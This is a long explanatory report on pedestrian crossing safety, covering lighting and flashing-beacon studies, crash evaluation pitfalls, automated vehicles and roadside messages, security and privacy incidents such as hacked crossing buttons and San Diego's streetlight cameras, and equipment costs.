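A study in Kalamazoo, Michigan, avoided several of these problems. Hu, Van Houten and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of crosswalk illuminators and rapid rectangular flashing beacons on speed reductions*, placed portable floodlights at four crossings and tried every lighting condition each night in random order. A change in season or traffic would therefore affect all the conditions alike. A member of the team in dark clothing put one foot in the crossing as a car reached a mark on the road, 43 metres away at the three crossings with a 30 mph limit. The team did this 3,228 times and counted the drivers who stopped:

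| Condition | Oakland Drive at Maple Street | Oakland Drive at Chevy Chase Boulevard | Rose Street | Parkview Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing street lighting | 12% | 7% | 28% | 4% |
| Floodlights always on | 42% | 26% | 32% | 27% |
| Floodlights triggered by the pedestrian | 38% | 22% | 35% | 25% |
| Flashing beacons only | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 27% |
| Beacons and triggered floodlights | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 56% |

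At the three poorly lit crossings, floodlights made drivers three to six times as likely to stop. On Rose Street, which already had the recommended 20 lux, they made no significant difference. This supports putting new lamps at dark crossings first.

Hu and colleagues had expected triggered lights to do better than permanent ones, because a sudden change in brightness might alert drivers. The triggered lights did slightly worse at all three dark crossings, although the difference in stopping was not significant. The pedestrian switched them on with a key fob, which simulated perfect detection, so a real sensor that missed people would do worse still. Triggered lights save electricity and limit stray light, but these results give a city that cares only about yielding no reason to prefer them.

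Beacons and floodlights worked much better together than either did alone. Hu and colleagues explain that the beacon draws the driver's attention, but only the floodlight makes the pedestrian easier to see. Only one crossing had both, so the size of the combined effect may differ elsewhere.

Even with both, 44% of drivers did not stop. Speed explains some of this, because drivers at the three 30 mph crossings averaged 34 mph. The marked distance assumed a one-second reaction and gentle braking from 30 mph. From 34 mph, the same reaction time and braking take 53 metres instead of 43, so a driver at the average speed had to brake harder than the study assumed. The random order does not remove the novelty effect, since the floodlights were temporary and stood on tripods.

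### Whether crashes fall

Yielding matters only if it prevents crashes, but crash counts exaggerate the benefit of equipment installed at a city's worst crossings, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a city has 1,000 equally dangerous crossings that average one crash each in three years. By chance alone, about 80 of them will have three or more crashes, with an average of 3.3. If the city fits those 80 with equipment that does nothing, they will still average one crash each over the next three years, an apparent reduction of 70%. The effect is smaller in real cities, where some crossings are more dangerous than others, but it always makes the equipment look more effective than it is.

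Seongdong, a district of Seoul, installed smart crosswalks that combine lighting, spoken guidance, number-plate recognition and warnings to drivers who cross the stop line. In *Seongdong-gu Sees 21.5% Decrease in Traffic Accidents After Installing Smart Crosswalks*, Park writes that the district reported 21.5% fewer pedestrian accidents, 46.4% fewer serious injuries and no deaths after installation. But OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public-sector innovation, says the district gave priority to places with many accidents or many pedestrians, so regression to the mean could account for much of the 21.5% fall. The observatory also reports an 84.3% drop in stop-line violations. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but drivers' fear of the number-plate camera may explain it better than the lights do.

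The most widely quoted estimate is that flashing beacons reduce pedestrian crashes by 47%. IIHS's *Pedestrian crossing improvements* (2026) repeats this figure without a margin of error. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install rectangular rapid flashing beacon (RRFB)*, the entry in the federal database of such estimates, gives a standard error of 37.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from eliminating all pedestrian crashes to increasing them by 26%.

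In December 2025, the Federal Highway Administration published a new evaluation covering five states. It compared crossings that have beacons with similar ones that do not, because installation dates were often missing. The result depends almost entirely on the comparison group:

| Crash type | Compared with uncontrolled crossings | Compared with uncontrolled and signalised crossings together |
|---|---|---|
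| Pedestrian | +19%, not significant | −43% |
| Pedestrian, at night | −7%, not significant | −52% |
| Rear-end | +38% | −48% |

Signals tend to be at busier junctions, which have more crashes regardless of equipment, so including them in the comparison makes beacons look more effective. The agency prefers the comparison with uncontrolled crossings, but had too few of them for a firm conclusion. Evaluations in Florida and Oregon that corrected for regression to the mean did estimate fewer pedestrian crashes. Flashing beacons probably help, but the 47% reduction is too unreliable to use for budgeting.

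The evidence for hybrid beacons is stronger. Avelar and Cicchino cite a before-and-after study of 186 Arizona sites, in which pedestrian crashes causing injury or death fell by 45%. Florida is testing ordinary traffic signals at mid-block crossings as another alternative. The Florida Department of Transportation compared video from 14 of these signals with video from five reference sites and found significantly fewer conflicts at the signals. Delays to drivers were also shorter than at hybrid beacons. The signals are too new for crash data to be available.

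### Other Korean evaluations

Studies of South Korean crossings have found different effects on driving speed. *활주로형 횡단보도의 교통안전 개선 효과 분석* (2025) measured speeds between 7 and 9 pm at "runway" crossings, which have rows of LED lights, in North Gyeongsang province. The average fell from 26.5 to 20.9 km/h, which shortens the stopping distance from about 15 metres to 11 for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly. Kwon and Cho (2025), in *Investigating the impact of safety warning system on road user behaviors*, used video to track people and vehicles before and after a city installed a crossing with LED lights in the road, sounds and electronic signs. Pedestrians became more aware of traffic, but their models suggest that vehicles may have sped up. One possible reason is that drivers relied on the system to keep people out of the road.

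Daegu will judge its new smart crosswalks by a satisfaction survey of 200 citizens. Smart City Korea's *From jaywalking warnings to green light extensions* (2025) reports that the survey is meant to prove that the equipment prevents accidents. A satisfaction survey cannot prove this, because people can be satisfied with a crossing that is no safer than before.

### Beacons triggered by video in New York

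A current project beside the Citi Field stadium in Queens has a much better baseline. ITS-NY's *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Video Analytics & Connected ITS Technologies* (2026), a presentation by New York State's transportation department, describes a crossing on a curved motorway ramp, where drivers have a poor view. A camera detects people in the crossing and turns on flashing beacons and a portable message sign. The department began recording in May 2025, a year before installing the beacons, and planned to start its before-and-after study in July 2026.

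About 10,200 vehicles and 420 pedestrians and cyclists use the crossing each day. In video samples from five days, staff found that only 9.8% of drivers yielded, with daily figures from 6.7% to 11.8%. If the beacons raise yielding as much as those in Kalamazoo did, the change will be clearly larger than this daily variation. A full year of data also covers all the seasons and the stadium's schedule of events.

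The system recorded 5,120 near misses in a year, two-thirds of them involving cyclists. These counts need an independent check because the detection unit comes from Derq, whose product is part of the department's test. The department chose the crossing after the police and the stadium raised concerns, so some regression to the mean is possible, and the presentation mentions no comparison site. Another difficulty is that the beacons will flash most of the time during the busiest hour on event days, when 398 people cross, or one every nine seconds.

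### From human drivers to automated vehicles

Changes in pedestrian behavior should benefit every kind of vehicle. If fewer people step out on "Don't Walk", both automated cars and human drivers meet fewer of them. Holding cross traffic on red for a slow walker should work at least as well for automated vehicles as for human drivers, because an automated vehicle should always obey a red light, and one that reliably does so doesn't need to detect the walker. In North Carolina, human drivers often went through the red light of a hybrid beacon.

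The yielding results apply much less well to automated cars, because they measure drivers' willingness to stop as well as their ability to see. On Rose Street, where the lighting was already good, 72% of drivers drove past a person with a foot in the crossing. Developers can program an automated car to give way to everyone it detects at a crossing, so a beacon would not make it yield more often to people it has already detected. Better lighting can still help its cameras, as it does in some automatic braking systems, but the rise from 26% to 85% in Bologna does not show how large that benefit would be.

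A flashing beacon triggered by a detector could also signal to an automated vehicle that someone is present, and the vehicle would need only a camera, not a radio, to receive the signal. The car's software would have to recognise the flashing pattern and slow down even if the car's own sensors had found nobody. None of these studies tested whether any vehicle does this. The increase in rear-end crashes at beacons also suggests that cars should not be programmed to stop for every flash.

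Researchers could test this with the Kalamazoo method. On streets where robotaxis pass regularly, they could switch the beacons and lamps on and off in random order and measure each robotaxi's speed at a fixed distance from a waiting pedestrian. Speed would be a better measure than whether the robotaxi stops, because robotaxis may stop almost every time whether the equipment is on or off, and any benefit would then appear only in how early they begin to slow.

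## Reported failures, tampering and misuse of data

The trials and before-and-after studies covered equipment that researchers had recently installed and were watching closely. A single incident report shows that a failure is possible in ordinary service, and sometimes what caused it, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the similar equipment that worked normally.

### Crossing buttons with factory passwords

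On 12 April 2025, crossing buttons in the Californian cities of Menlo Park, Redwood City and Palo Alto began to play imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. AFP's *Silicon Valley crosswalks hacked to mock Musk, Zuckerberg* (2025) reports that the voices replaced the usual "walk" and "wait" instructions. The news reports mention no change to the lights or their timing.

Most people took the fake voices as a joke, but blind pedestrians rely on the recorded instructions to know when to cross. The disability-rights site LFLegal (2025) calls the removal of these instructions a civil rights violation. According to the local newspaper The Almanac, all three jurisdictions responded by disabling the systems. This stopped the fake voices but still left blind pedestrians without recordings to tell them when to cross.

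In *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, Hernandez used emails obtained under California's public records law to show that Caltrans, the state transportation department, had never changed the manufacturer's passwords. This explains the tampering in Menlo Park, where Caltrans ran the affected buttons. The cause in the other two cities is less certain. Redwood City said that users had gained access through the manufacturer's app, which anyone could download, and Palo Alto declined to comment. The manufacturer, Polara, said the intruders had used "valid credentials", which could include a factory password.

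Polara withdrew the app within 48 hours and later republished it with stricter password requirements. It also added a lockout after two wrong attempts and let cities switch off the wireless connection. Two guesses at a random four-digit code have a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, but the lockout gives no protection if the city has never changed the factory code.

Caltrans then found other intersections with passwords that needed changing. In a similar incident in Denver, newly installed buttons still had their default passwords when the city powered them on, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Hijack Denver Crosswalk Signals*. A city could prevent this by accepting each new device only after someone has changed its password and recorded the change.

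Intruders did not alter the recordings in Menlo Park's older crosswalk buttons because they would have had to open a locked or closed box. A technician, or anyone else with a phone and the password, can adjust newer buttons from the pavement over Bluetooth. Smart crosswalks could have the same weakness because they also need settings that staff can change, often remotely. But the incidents involved only audio equipment and are not evidence that anyone has altered a pedestrian detection or a message to a car.

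### Signatures and what they leave unproved

A false message could make a car brake when nobody is crossing or, if its software relied too heavily on roadside data, fail to slow for a pedestrian. The main defence is a digital signature, a code that the roadside unit computes from the message using a secret key. The car checks the code with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate from an authority the car trusts. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails.

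The certificate also states what its holder may send. ETSI's *TS 103 324* (2023), the European standard for sharing detections, requires a receiver to discard any message that its sender has no permission to send. The 2023 version lets a certificate authorise a sender to share detections, but defines no finer permissions, such as one for reporting pedestrians only.

A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. A roadside unit with a misaligned camera will sign messages that give the wrong position, and an intruder who logs in with a factory password may be able to make the unit sign false detections. The security of the whole system therefore depends on routine tasks such as changing passwords and checking the aim of sensors.

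A draft American guide, SAE's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), covers the signal controller and the time source as well as the radio, because messages with a clock error like the one in New York's thermal sensors would otherwise be sent with a valid signature. But the guide focuses on warnings about running red lights, and it defines a connected intersection by its signal and map messages, with position corrections as an option. A city that wants to send pedestrian detections will probably have to specify further checks itself.

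Carmakers also need a reason to trust messages from thousands of connected intersections that different agencies maintain. To address this, Utah DOT (2026) used a corridor in the Salt Lake City area to develop a process for verifying intersections and giving them credentials.

Security measures can themselves cause failures, because a unit with a certificate problem is no more useful to a car than one without power. In New York's pilot, faults involving certificates blocked the signal messages for months.

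### Plausibility checks

A signed message can be wrong, so the car should also check whether it is plausible. *SafeCoop* (2025), a study of vehicles that share information, combines three checks. The first looks for a sender that disagrees with the majority, the second compares each message with the car's own observations, and the third compares it with the same sender's previous message. For example, if a pedestrian's reported position moves 10 metres in a tenth of a second, the message is wrong, because no pedestrian can move at 100 m/s. But a false pedestrian moving at walking speed would pass the third check.

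Checking reports against the car's own sensors is more difficult, because a roadside sensor is most valuable when it reports somebody the car cannot detect. A car that rejected every report it could not confirm would ignore a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. *SafeCoop* therefore compares reports only where the fields of view overlap. A report is contradicted if the car has a clear view of the reported location and detects nobody there, but only unconfirmed if a parked van blocks the view.

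An unconfirmed report can still be useful if the car responds gently. In the earlier example, a car doing 40 km/h received a message when it was 23 metres from the man. Suppose it braked at 2 m/s² until its own sensors detected him, and then braked firmly. Allowing 0.3 seconds for each reaction, it would stop 2.7 metres short of him. If the message was false, the car would have slowed by about 6 km/h by the time it could see past the van, and could then speed up again. A car that braked firmly for every unconfirmed report would stop a few metres sooner, but anyone able to send false reports could make it stop suddenly in front of other traffic.

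Researchers have found weaknesses in these checks too. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows that false shared detections can lead to unsafe driving without triggering some existing checks. It also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and is better at spotting small, local changes. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) demonstrates an attack that makes a consistency check wrongly attribute a disagreement to an honest participant, so that the system gives less weight to that participant's data or excludes the participant. Roadside units could be especially vulnerable to this attack because a unit will often be the only participant to report a hidden person.

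The second study assumes an attacker who knows the target's detection software and the thresholds of its defences in detail, whereas tampering with the crossing buttons required only a password. Security researchers often assume such detailed knowledge, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but gives little indication of how likely such an attack is on a street.

### The San Francisco power cut

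On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

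This had worked in smaller outages. From about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than staff could handle them, and some cars remained at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, or 20 a minute together. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars.

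In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car was recorded as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, so the total overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

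The SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side:

| Record | 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reported incidents involving automated vehicles, 2 pm to midnight | 42, compared with 6 identified for the previous Saturday |
| Incidents in which a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle | 7, with one delay of 41 minutes |
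| Emergency responses that the fire department says Waymo cars hindered | 3, including an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes |
| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's emergency hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |

The SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, cautions that its staff did not keep these records to evaluate automated vehicles. Busy workers left many incidents unreported, and the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The ambulance delay, however, is well documented. A disabled Waymo stopped the ambulance on its way to a call. Staff first rang the hotline at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when a field team would arrive.

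The backup failed because it could cope with one dark signal but not with hundreds at once. Pedestrian detection was not at fault, and the cars were not relying on V2I messages. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

The same kind of event would also shut down roadside sensors and radios that lack batteries or their own power source. A connected car would then lose the data from this equipment just as the streets became darker and the junctions more confusing. The solar-powered sensor nodes in Waterloo do not depend directly on the grid, but they still need a working network to send their data.

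Waymo says it is now alerted when requests about dark signals suddenly increase and can mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars ask for help less often. These changes address the cause Waymo identified, but not every large disruption. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked the state for standards on automated vehicles in emergencies and at major events.

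### Why silence must not mean "no pedestrian"

A car may receive no message about a pedestrian because the crossing is empty, or because the roadside unit has lost power, its certificate has expired, or ice has covered its sensor. If the car always interprets the lack of a message as an empty crossing, any of these failures can lead it to assume the road is clear when someone is crossing.

Even a working unit leaves people out of some messages. Under the ETSI standard, it may leave out pedestrians it has recently reported. It also omits detections below a quality threshold, and may drop the least valuable ones when the radio channel is crowded. A single message that lists nobody is therefore weak evidence that no pedestrians are present.

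A unit that reports an area as empty must also describe where it can detect people and how reliably. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) explains that a message can include the number and types of sensors, the areas they cover, and any current departure from their normal capabilities. The ETSI standard also lets the sender indicate whether its confidence applies to areas hidden behind objects. Without this indication, a car could assume that the space behind a bus is empty when the roadside camera could not see there either.

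| What the car receives | What it can conclude | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a person in a place the car cannot see | Someone may be there | Slow down, and brake harder once an onboard sensor detects the person |
| A report of a person in a place that looks empty to the car | One of the two is wrong | Slow gently and report the disagreement |
| A message that lists nobody and does not describe the area covered | Almost nothing | Rely on onboard sensors |
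| A message that a described area is empty | A person there is less likely | Rely on onboard sensors, without driving faster |
| No message | Nothing | Rely on onboard sensors |

The fourth row is cautious even though the unit has reported that the area is empty, because a roadside detector can miss people. Suppose someone is on a crossing 3% of the time, as in the earlier example of a quiet crossing, and the detector misses 5% of people. If 5,000 connected cars a day pass at random moments, seven or eight of them will receive an "empty" message while someone is crossing. This does little harm if the cars drive as carefully as they would without the message, but if they speed up, the equipment has made the crossing more dangerous for the people it misses.

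Under the rule, an operator can use roadside sensors only to slow its cars for people they would otherwise detect late, not to get the cars through town faster. That limits the commercial appeal of the data, but it also means that a car is no worse off at a crossing with a broken unit than at an ordinary crossing.

A car relying on its onboard sensors can choose a speed that suits what it can see. It should not have to stop, since a stopped car can obstruct an ambulance, as reported in San Francisco. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the automated car in the earlier table can stop in time from 30 km/h on a dry road without receiving any message.

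Cities also need to know when a unit has stopped transmitting, and New York's pilot used vehicles to find out. U.S. DOT's *With an eye on safer travel in the future* describes how each vehicle recorded the first and last message it received from a junction, along with the signal strength. The traffic management centre could use these records to map each radio's range and send someone to repair the weak or inactive ones. The records would not reveal a dirty camera, which needs a separate check of the detections.

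### San Diego's streetlight cameras

In 2016, San Diego approved a $30 million project to fit streetlights with efficient lamps and sensors. About 3,000 lights received sensor units to collect data on traffic, parking and air quality. According to Vice's *Streetlight Spy Cameras Have Led to a Massive Privacy Backlash*, the units could also record video and sound, and police discovered the video nearly two years later and began using it in criminal investigations.

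Most residents learned about the cameras from news reports in 2019, as In These Times recounts in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*. City officials held public meetings, but Voice of San Diego found that these came more than two years after the council approved the devices.

San Diego's contract expired in June 2020, but the supplier kept the cameras on so that the police could still get footage, according to Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance*. The cameras had been bought to collect traffic data, but by then they were running only for the police. That September, the mayor ordered the city to deactivate the sensors and cameras until it had rules for them (Cities Today's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* covers the order and the first vote on those rules).

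San Diego's city council passed its surveillance technology ordinance in 2022. The ordinance requires departments to publish an impact report and a use policy for each surveillance technology, and requires the city to review approved technologies every year. In August 2023, the council approved police cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights, Axios reported in *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). These were the first technologies to complete the new process, according to the City of San Diego's *SDPD receives City Council approval* (2023).

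The city had loosened the rules a month earlier by narrowing the definition of surveillance technology and extending the deadline for reviewing existing tools. Cities Today reports that the deadline moved by three years, to 2026. Without the extension, the city would probably have had to stop using some tools that its staff relied on every day.

People disagree about whether the police use of the cameras was misuse. The current mayor, Todd Gloria, argues that the cameras help hold criminals accountable, and the council openly approved that purpose in 2023. The stronger criticism is that in earlier years the city let the police use cameras it had installed for a different purpose, without public rules.

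The new police cameras have clearer limits. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* (2024) says they record around the clock and read number plates, but do not use facial recognition. Only authorised staff may view the footage. The department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025) also rules out collecting data on direction of travel and stationary vehicles, although the original project began as a way to gather that sort of traffic data.

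The same could happen with a camera that detects pedestrians for passing cars, because it uses much the same hardware. A policy on access helps, but a later council can change it. If the city never stores the footage, a later policy change cannot make it available.

### Keeping less data

New York tried to limit the data its connected-vehicle pilot kept. Earlier research projects had stored every message, but the city lacked the bandwidth for that. It also feared that a court or a member of the public could demand the data. Someone might then identify a driver by matching police records with the vehicle's movements, which were sent ten times a second.

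Each vehicle in the pilot kept a log of messages, which it overwrote every five minutes. When the system issued a warning, or would have issued one in silent mode, the vehicle saved the data from about 10 seconds before to 20 seconds after. It encrypted this record and sent it to the traffic management centre, which obscured identifying details before analysing it. If each of the pilot's 189,374 warnings and other events had produced a full record, the city would have kept about half an hour of driving data per vehicle over eleven months.

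Removing identifying details from the pilot's data meant that researchers could not link its vehicles to police crash records. A city could reduce this problem by asking an independent body to match the records before anyone removes those details, and to release only the totals.

New York's method protects drivers who carry a radio but not people filmed by a roadside camera, who have no device to adjust and usually don't know the camera is there. For them, the better safeguard is to process the video on the pole or in the signal cabinet and delete each image at once. Only the type, position and movement of each person need to leave the junction. Such messages also arrived much faster than images in the Waterloo network.

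Processing images on the pole protects privacy only if the equipment then deletes them. San Diego's sensor units also turned street scenes into data about traffic and parking, but they kept video that the police could retrieve. A city could forbid stored video and remote viewing in its contract for a smart crosswalk, and hire someone to try to recover footage before accepting the equipment. Thermal cameras and lidar reduce the risk further because they capture little that would identify a face, though both can record where someone walked.

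If a city deleted all the data, no one could check afterwards whether the detector had missed someone. The independent audit described earlier needs video, and a crash investigation might too. A city can record video for the audit alone, with a separate camera, signs at the crossing and a fixed deletion date. For crashes, it could use an overwriting log like New York's and save half a minute of detections when a car brakes hard or a collision occurs. But if the detector missed the pedestrian, the saved detections would not include that person, and investigators would need video from another source.

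## What the equipment costs and what else the money could buy

The radio on a signal pole costs a few thousand dollars, but American agencies have paid more than ten times that for a crossing that detects people and warns approaching vehicles. Most of the difference pays for sensors, wiring and staff time.

### Prices of the parts

The U.S. Department of Transportation (U.S. DOT) keeps a public database of what agencies pay, or expect to pay, for traffic technology. One recent entry, *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025), gives estimates from Tennessee's transportation department. U.S. DOT's *ITS for Nighttime Safety* (2024) reports the price for flashing beacons, which comes from Vermont. The estimates for detectors and signal cabinets come from ITS America (2023), a trade association that wants a national rollout of vehicle radios. Two of the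 prices below are more than twenty years old.

| Item | Price | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit, with integration | $3,000–5,000 | U.S. DOT, 2025 |
| Detection for a whole junction, such as radar | $20,000–40,000 | ITS America, 2023 |
| Microwave pedestrian detection for a junction | $6,240 | U.S. DOT, 2001 |
| Flashing beacons for one crossing | $10,000 | U.S. DOT, 2024 |
| Crossing lamps for three lanes, installed | $19,600–29,900 | U.S. DOT, 2003 |
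| New signal controller | $4,000–5,000 | U.S. DOT, 2025 |
| New controller, cabinet and other features | $20,000–25,000 | ITS America, 2023 |
| Fibre link to one site | $20,000 or more | U.S. DOT, 2025 |
| Cellular link to one site | $1,000–1,500, plus monthly data | U.S. DOT, 2025 |

The price of a detector depends on what it has to do. U.S. DOT's *Pedestrian Detection Infrared* lists a simple sensor at $300 to $500 before installation, and a typical crossing needs two. Such a sensor can request a walk signal, but it is unlikely to give a car the position and speed of each person. That takes cameras, radar or lidar, and a computer to process their data. Traffic cameras have cost from under $2,000 to $20,000 each, according to U.S. DOT's *ITS for Safe Intersections* (2025).

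Few prices for roadside lidar are public, probably because suppliers quote for complete systems. A planning manager in Bellevue, Washington, told Traffic Technology Today that lidar lowers costs, but another city would need its own quote to know whether lidar would lower its costs too.

The lamp price is a poor guide to what the floodlights that worked in Kalamazoo would cost. It covers four lamps per lane and a push button, so it seems to be for a row of warning lights in the road. The cost of a lamp on a pole probably depends mostly on whether a pole and a power cable are already in the right place.

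### From a radio to a working crossing

Georgia's transportation department put the cost of a roadside unit at $4,150, made up of $1,300 for the device, $850 for deployment and $2,000 for configuration. U.S. DOT's *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs Revealed Annual Roadside Units* (2024) gives these figures and also puts the cost of equipping 22 junctions in Minnesota at $1 million. According to the National Academies, the 22 radios cost $100,000, about a tenth of that total.

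The cost also depends on what equipment is already installed. U.S. DOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), which draws on ten deployments, reports that upgrading a signal controller cost between $2,200 and $13,000. Maryland DOT's *Pedestrian in Signalized Crosswalk Warning (Transit)* gives the state's planning price for fibre as $158,000 a mile. None of these price lists shows sensor calibration separately, although a camera misaligned by half a degree can cause the system to misjudge where a pedestrian is.

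The Cleveland bus trial is one of two small projects that give the best guide to the cost of a complete crossing. Its street equipment cost $82,768 at a junction with signals, $71,772 at one without and $52,696 at a mid-block crossing, an average of $69,078. The whole system cost $359,441. If all the money not spent on street equipment went on the 24 buses, each bus cost about $6,300 to equip.

Maryland spent $84,000 on a pedestrian warning system at one junction in 2020 and 2021. The supplier received $50,000 for the radio, sensors, system, some installation work and a year's maintenance. The other $34,000 paid for design, management, reviews and further installation work. The state expects later sites to cost less because its staff had to learn the technology on this one. But the signal equipment at this junction was fairly new, and a junction with an old signal cabinet could cost more.

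ITS America's estimate for a small deployment looks much lower, at $1.5 million to $2.7 million for 100 junctions, or $15,000 to $27,000 each. It is unlikely to include pedestrian detection at every site, because detection alone would cost $2 million to $4 million at the association's own prices, and the plan requires only signal, map and position-correction messages. A city could spend the full amount and still be unable to alert cars to people crossing.

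### Running costs and replacement

Tennessee estimates that security certificates cost $30 to $40 a month for each roadside unit and management software costs $50 to $200, or $960 to $2,880 a year for both. Washington State lists $2,000 to $3,000 a year for operating and maintaining each connected junction.

The survey of state agencies gives annual maintenance as $1,800 to $3,500 per unit, "or 2% to 5%" of the original hardware and labour costs. The dollar and percentage ranges cannot describe the same equipment, because the survey's highest installation cost is $7,450 per site, and 5% of that is $373. The dollar figures agree better with Washington's and are safer for a budget.

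Electricity adds little to the cost. Sensors and a computer that together draw 200 watts use about 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $260 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data links can cost more than expected. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Kuhn, Balke and Simek, 2022) reports that, according to members of the Tampa team, a cellular charge that seemed small for one roadside unit became a large bill for many. Repairs to participants' cars were another unforeseen cost.

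U.S. DOT estimates that a roadside unit lasts 10 to 20 years, but a change of radio standard can cut that short. Tennessee has 125 units on a motorway near Nashville that use the older DSRC standard. U.S. DOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025) puts the cost of upgrading them at $1.8 million in its text but $950,000 in its table, which works out to between $7,600 and $14,400 a unit.

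### Why project totals mislead

New York's estimated $23.5 million works out to $50,000 for each of its 470 roadside units, and Tampa's $27 million works out to $675,000 for each of the 40 it planned. This thirteenfold difference should not be read as a difference in the price of a roadside unit.

The totals cover far more than street equipment. U.S. DOT breaks down New York's estimate:

| Category | Cost | Share |
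|---|---|---|
| Devices for vehicles and roadside | $6.3 million | 27% |
| Design, management and procurement | $5.8 million | 25% |
| Installation, integration and maintenance | $5.6 million | 24% |
| Measuring performance | $2.7 million | 11% |
| Software | $1.5 million | 6% |
| Changes to existing infrastructure | $0.7 million | 3% |
| Travel, outreach and training | $0.9 million | 4% |

A city that copied the design would not have to pay for all of the research again, and doubling the number of junctions would not double the software needed. The estimate also dates from the planning stage, when New York expected to equip about 8,000 vehicles and 354 roadside sites. It eventually equipped 3,000 vehicles and 470 sites, so dividing the planned cost by the final number of units combines figures from two different versions of the project.

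Tampa's figures also don't give the cost of a single crossing. An early U.S. Department of Transportation estimate was $19.1 million for a project with 1,600 cars. THEA's *USDOT-Funded CV Pilot Concludes Its $27M Initiative* (2022) gives a total of $27 million, but that covers 2015 to 2022 and includes later work with carmakers, so the difference is not simply an overrun. The money also paid for warnings about wrong-way driving, queues and streetcars. Only one crossing was set up for the pedestrian warning, and neither the full $27 million nor one-fortieth of it is a sound estimate of what that crossing cost.

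What a city needs is the cost of the next crossing. Cleveland and Maryland come closest to providing it.

### A formula for the benefit

A simple formula gives the number of crashes that roadside messages might prevent in a year:

crashes prevented = N × m × v × a

*N* is the number of pedestrian crashes a year at the equipped crossings, *m* is the share of vehicles that can receive and use the message, *v* is the share of crashes in which the driver or car could not see the pedestrian in time, and *a* is the share of those crashes that a message would prevent.

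Because the formula multiplies its terms, one weak link limits the whole benefit. Excellent sensors cannot make up for a connected share of 5%.

Consider a city with 100 equipped crossings. The following values are assumptions for illustration:

- Each crossing has 0.4 pedestrian injury crashes a year, so N is 40. This is close to the rate of one every 2.3 years that New York estimated for corners without physical daylighting.
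- The view was the problem in 30% of crashes.
- Messages prevent half of those crashes when the vehicle is connected. This would be the case if the detector found 90% of people, 90% of messages arrived in time and 60% of the warned vehicles then avoided the crash.
- Each crossing costs $70,000 to equip, as in Cleveland, and $4,000 a year to run, including power and cleaning and checking the sensors. Over ten years, the 100 crossings cost $11 million.

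| Connected vehicles | Crashes prevented per year | Crashes prevented in ten years | Cost per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 3 | $3.7 million |
| 30% | 1.8 | 18 | $610,000 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 48 | $230,000 |

The city has 400 crashes in those ten years, so even with 80% of vehicles connected, the messages prevent about one in eight.

The weakest parts of the calculation are v and a, because no trial has measured either on a street. With 30% of vehicles connected, the city would avoid 0.3 crashes a year if the view was the problem in 10% of crashes and messages prevented a quarter of those. If the two values were 50% and 80%, it would avoid 4.8. That 16-fold difference is as large as the effect of raising the share of connected vehicles from 5% to 80%.

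The formula also assumes that connected vehicles have the same crash risk as others. Most will be new cars with better automatic braking, which should already prevent some of the crashes that a message could. This makes the estimates for messages somewhat too high.

### When the connected share could rise

A city can do little to raise the share of cars that are connected. U.S. DOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology for Roadway Safety* (2024) estimates that an in-vehicle radio module costs $50 to $222, but Tennessee estimates that buying and integrating a separate unit costs $2,000 to $3,000. In a city with 200,000 cars, raising the share from 5% to 30% with separate units would cost $100 million to $150 million, about ten times as much as the crossings. Tampa's expressway authority told Kuhn and colleagues that it did not plan to pay for more radios in private vehicles.

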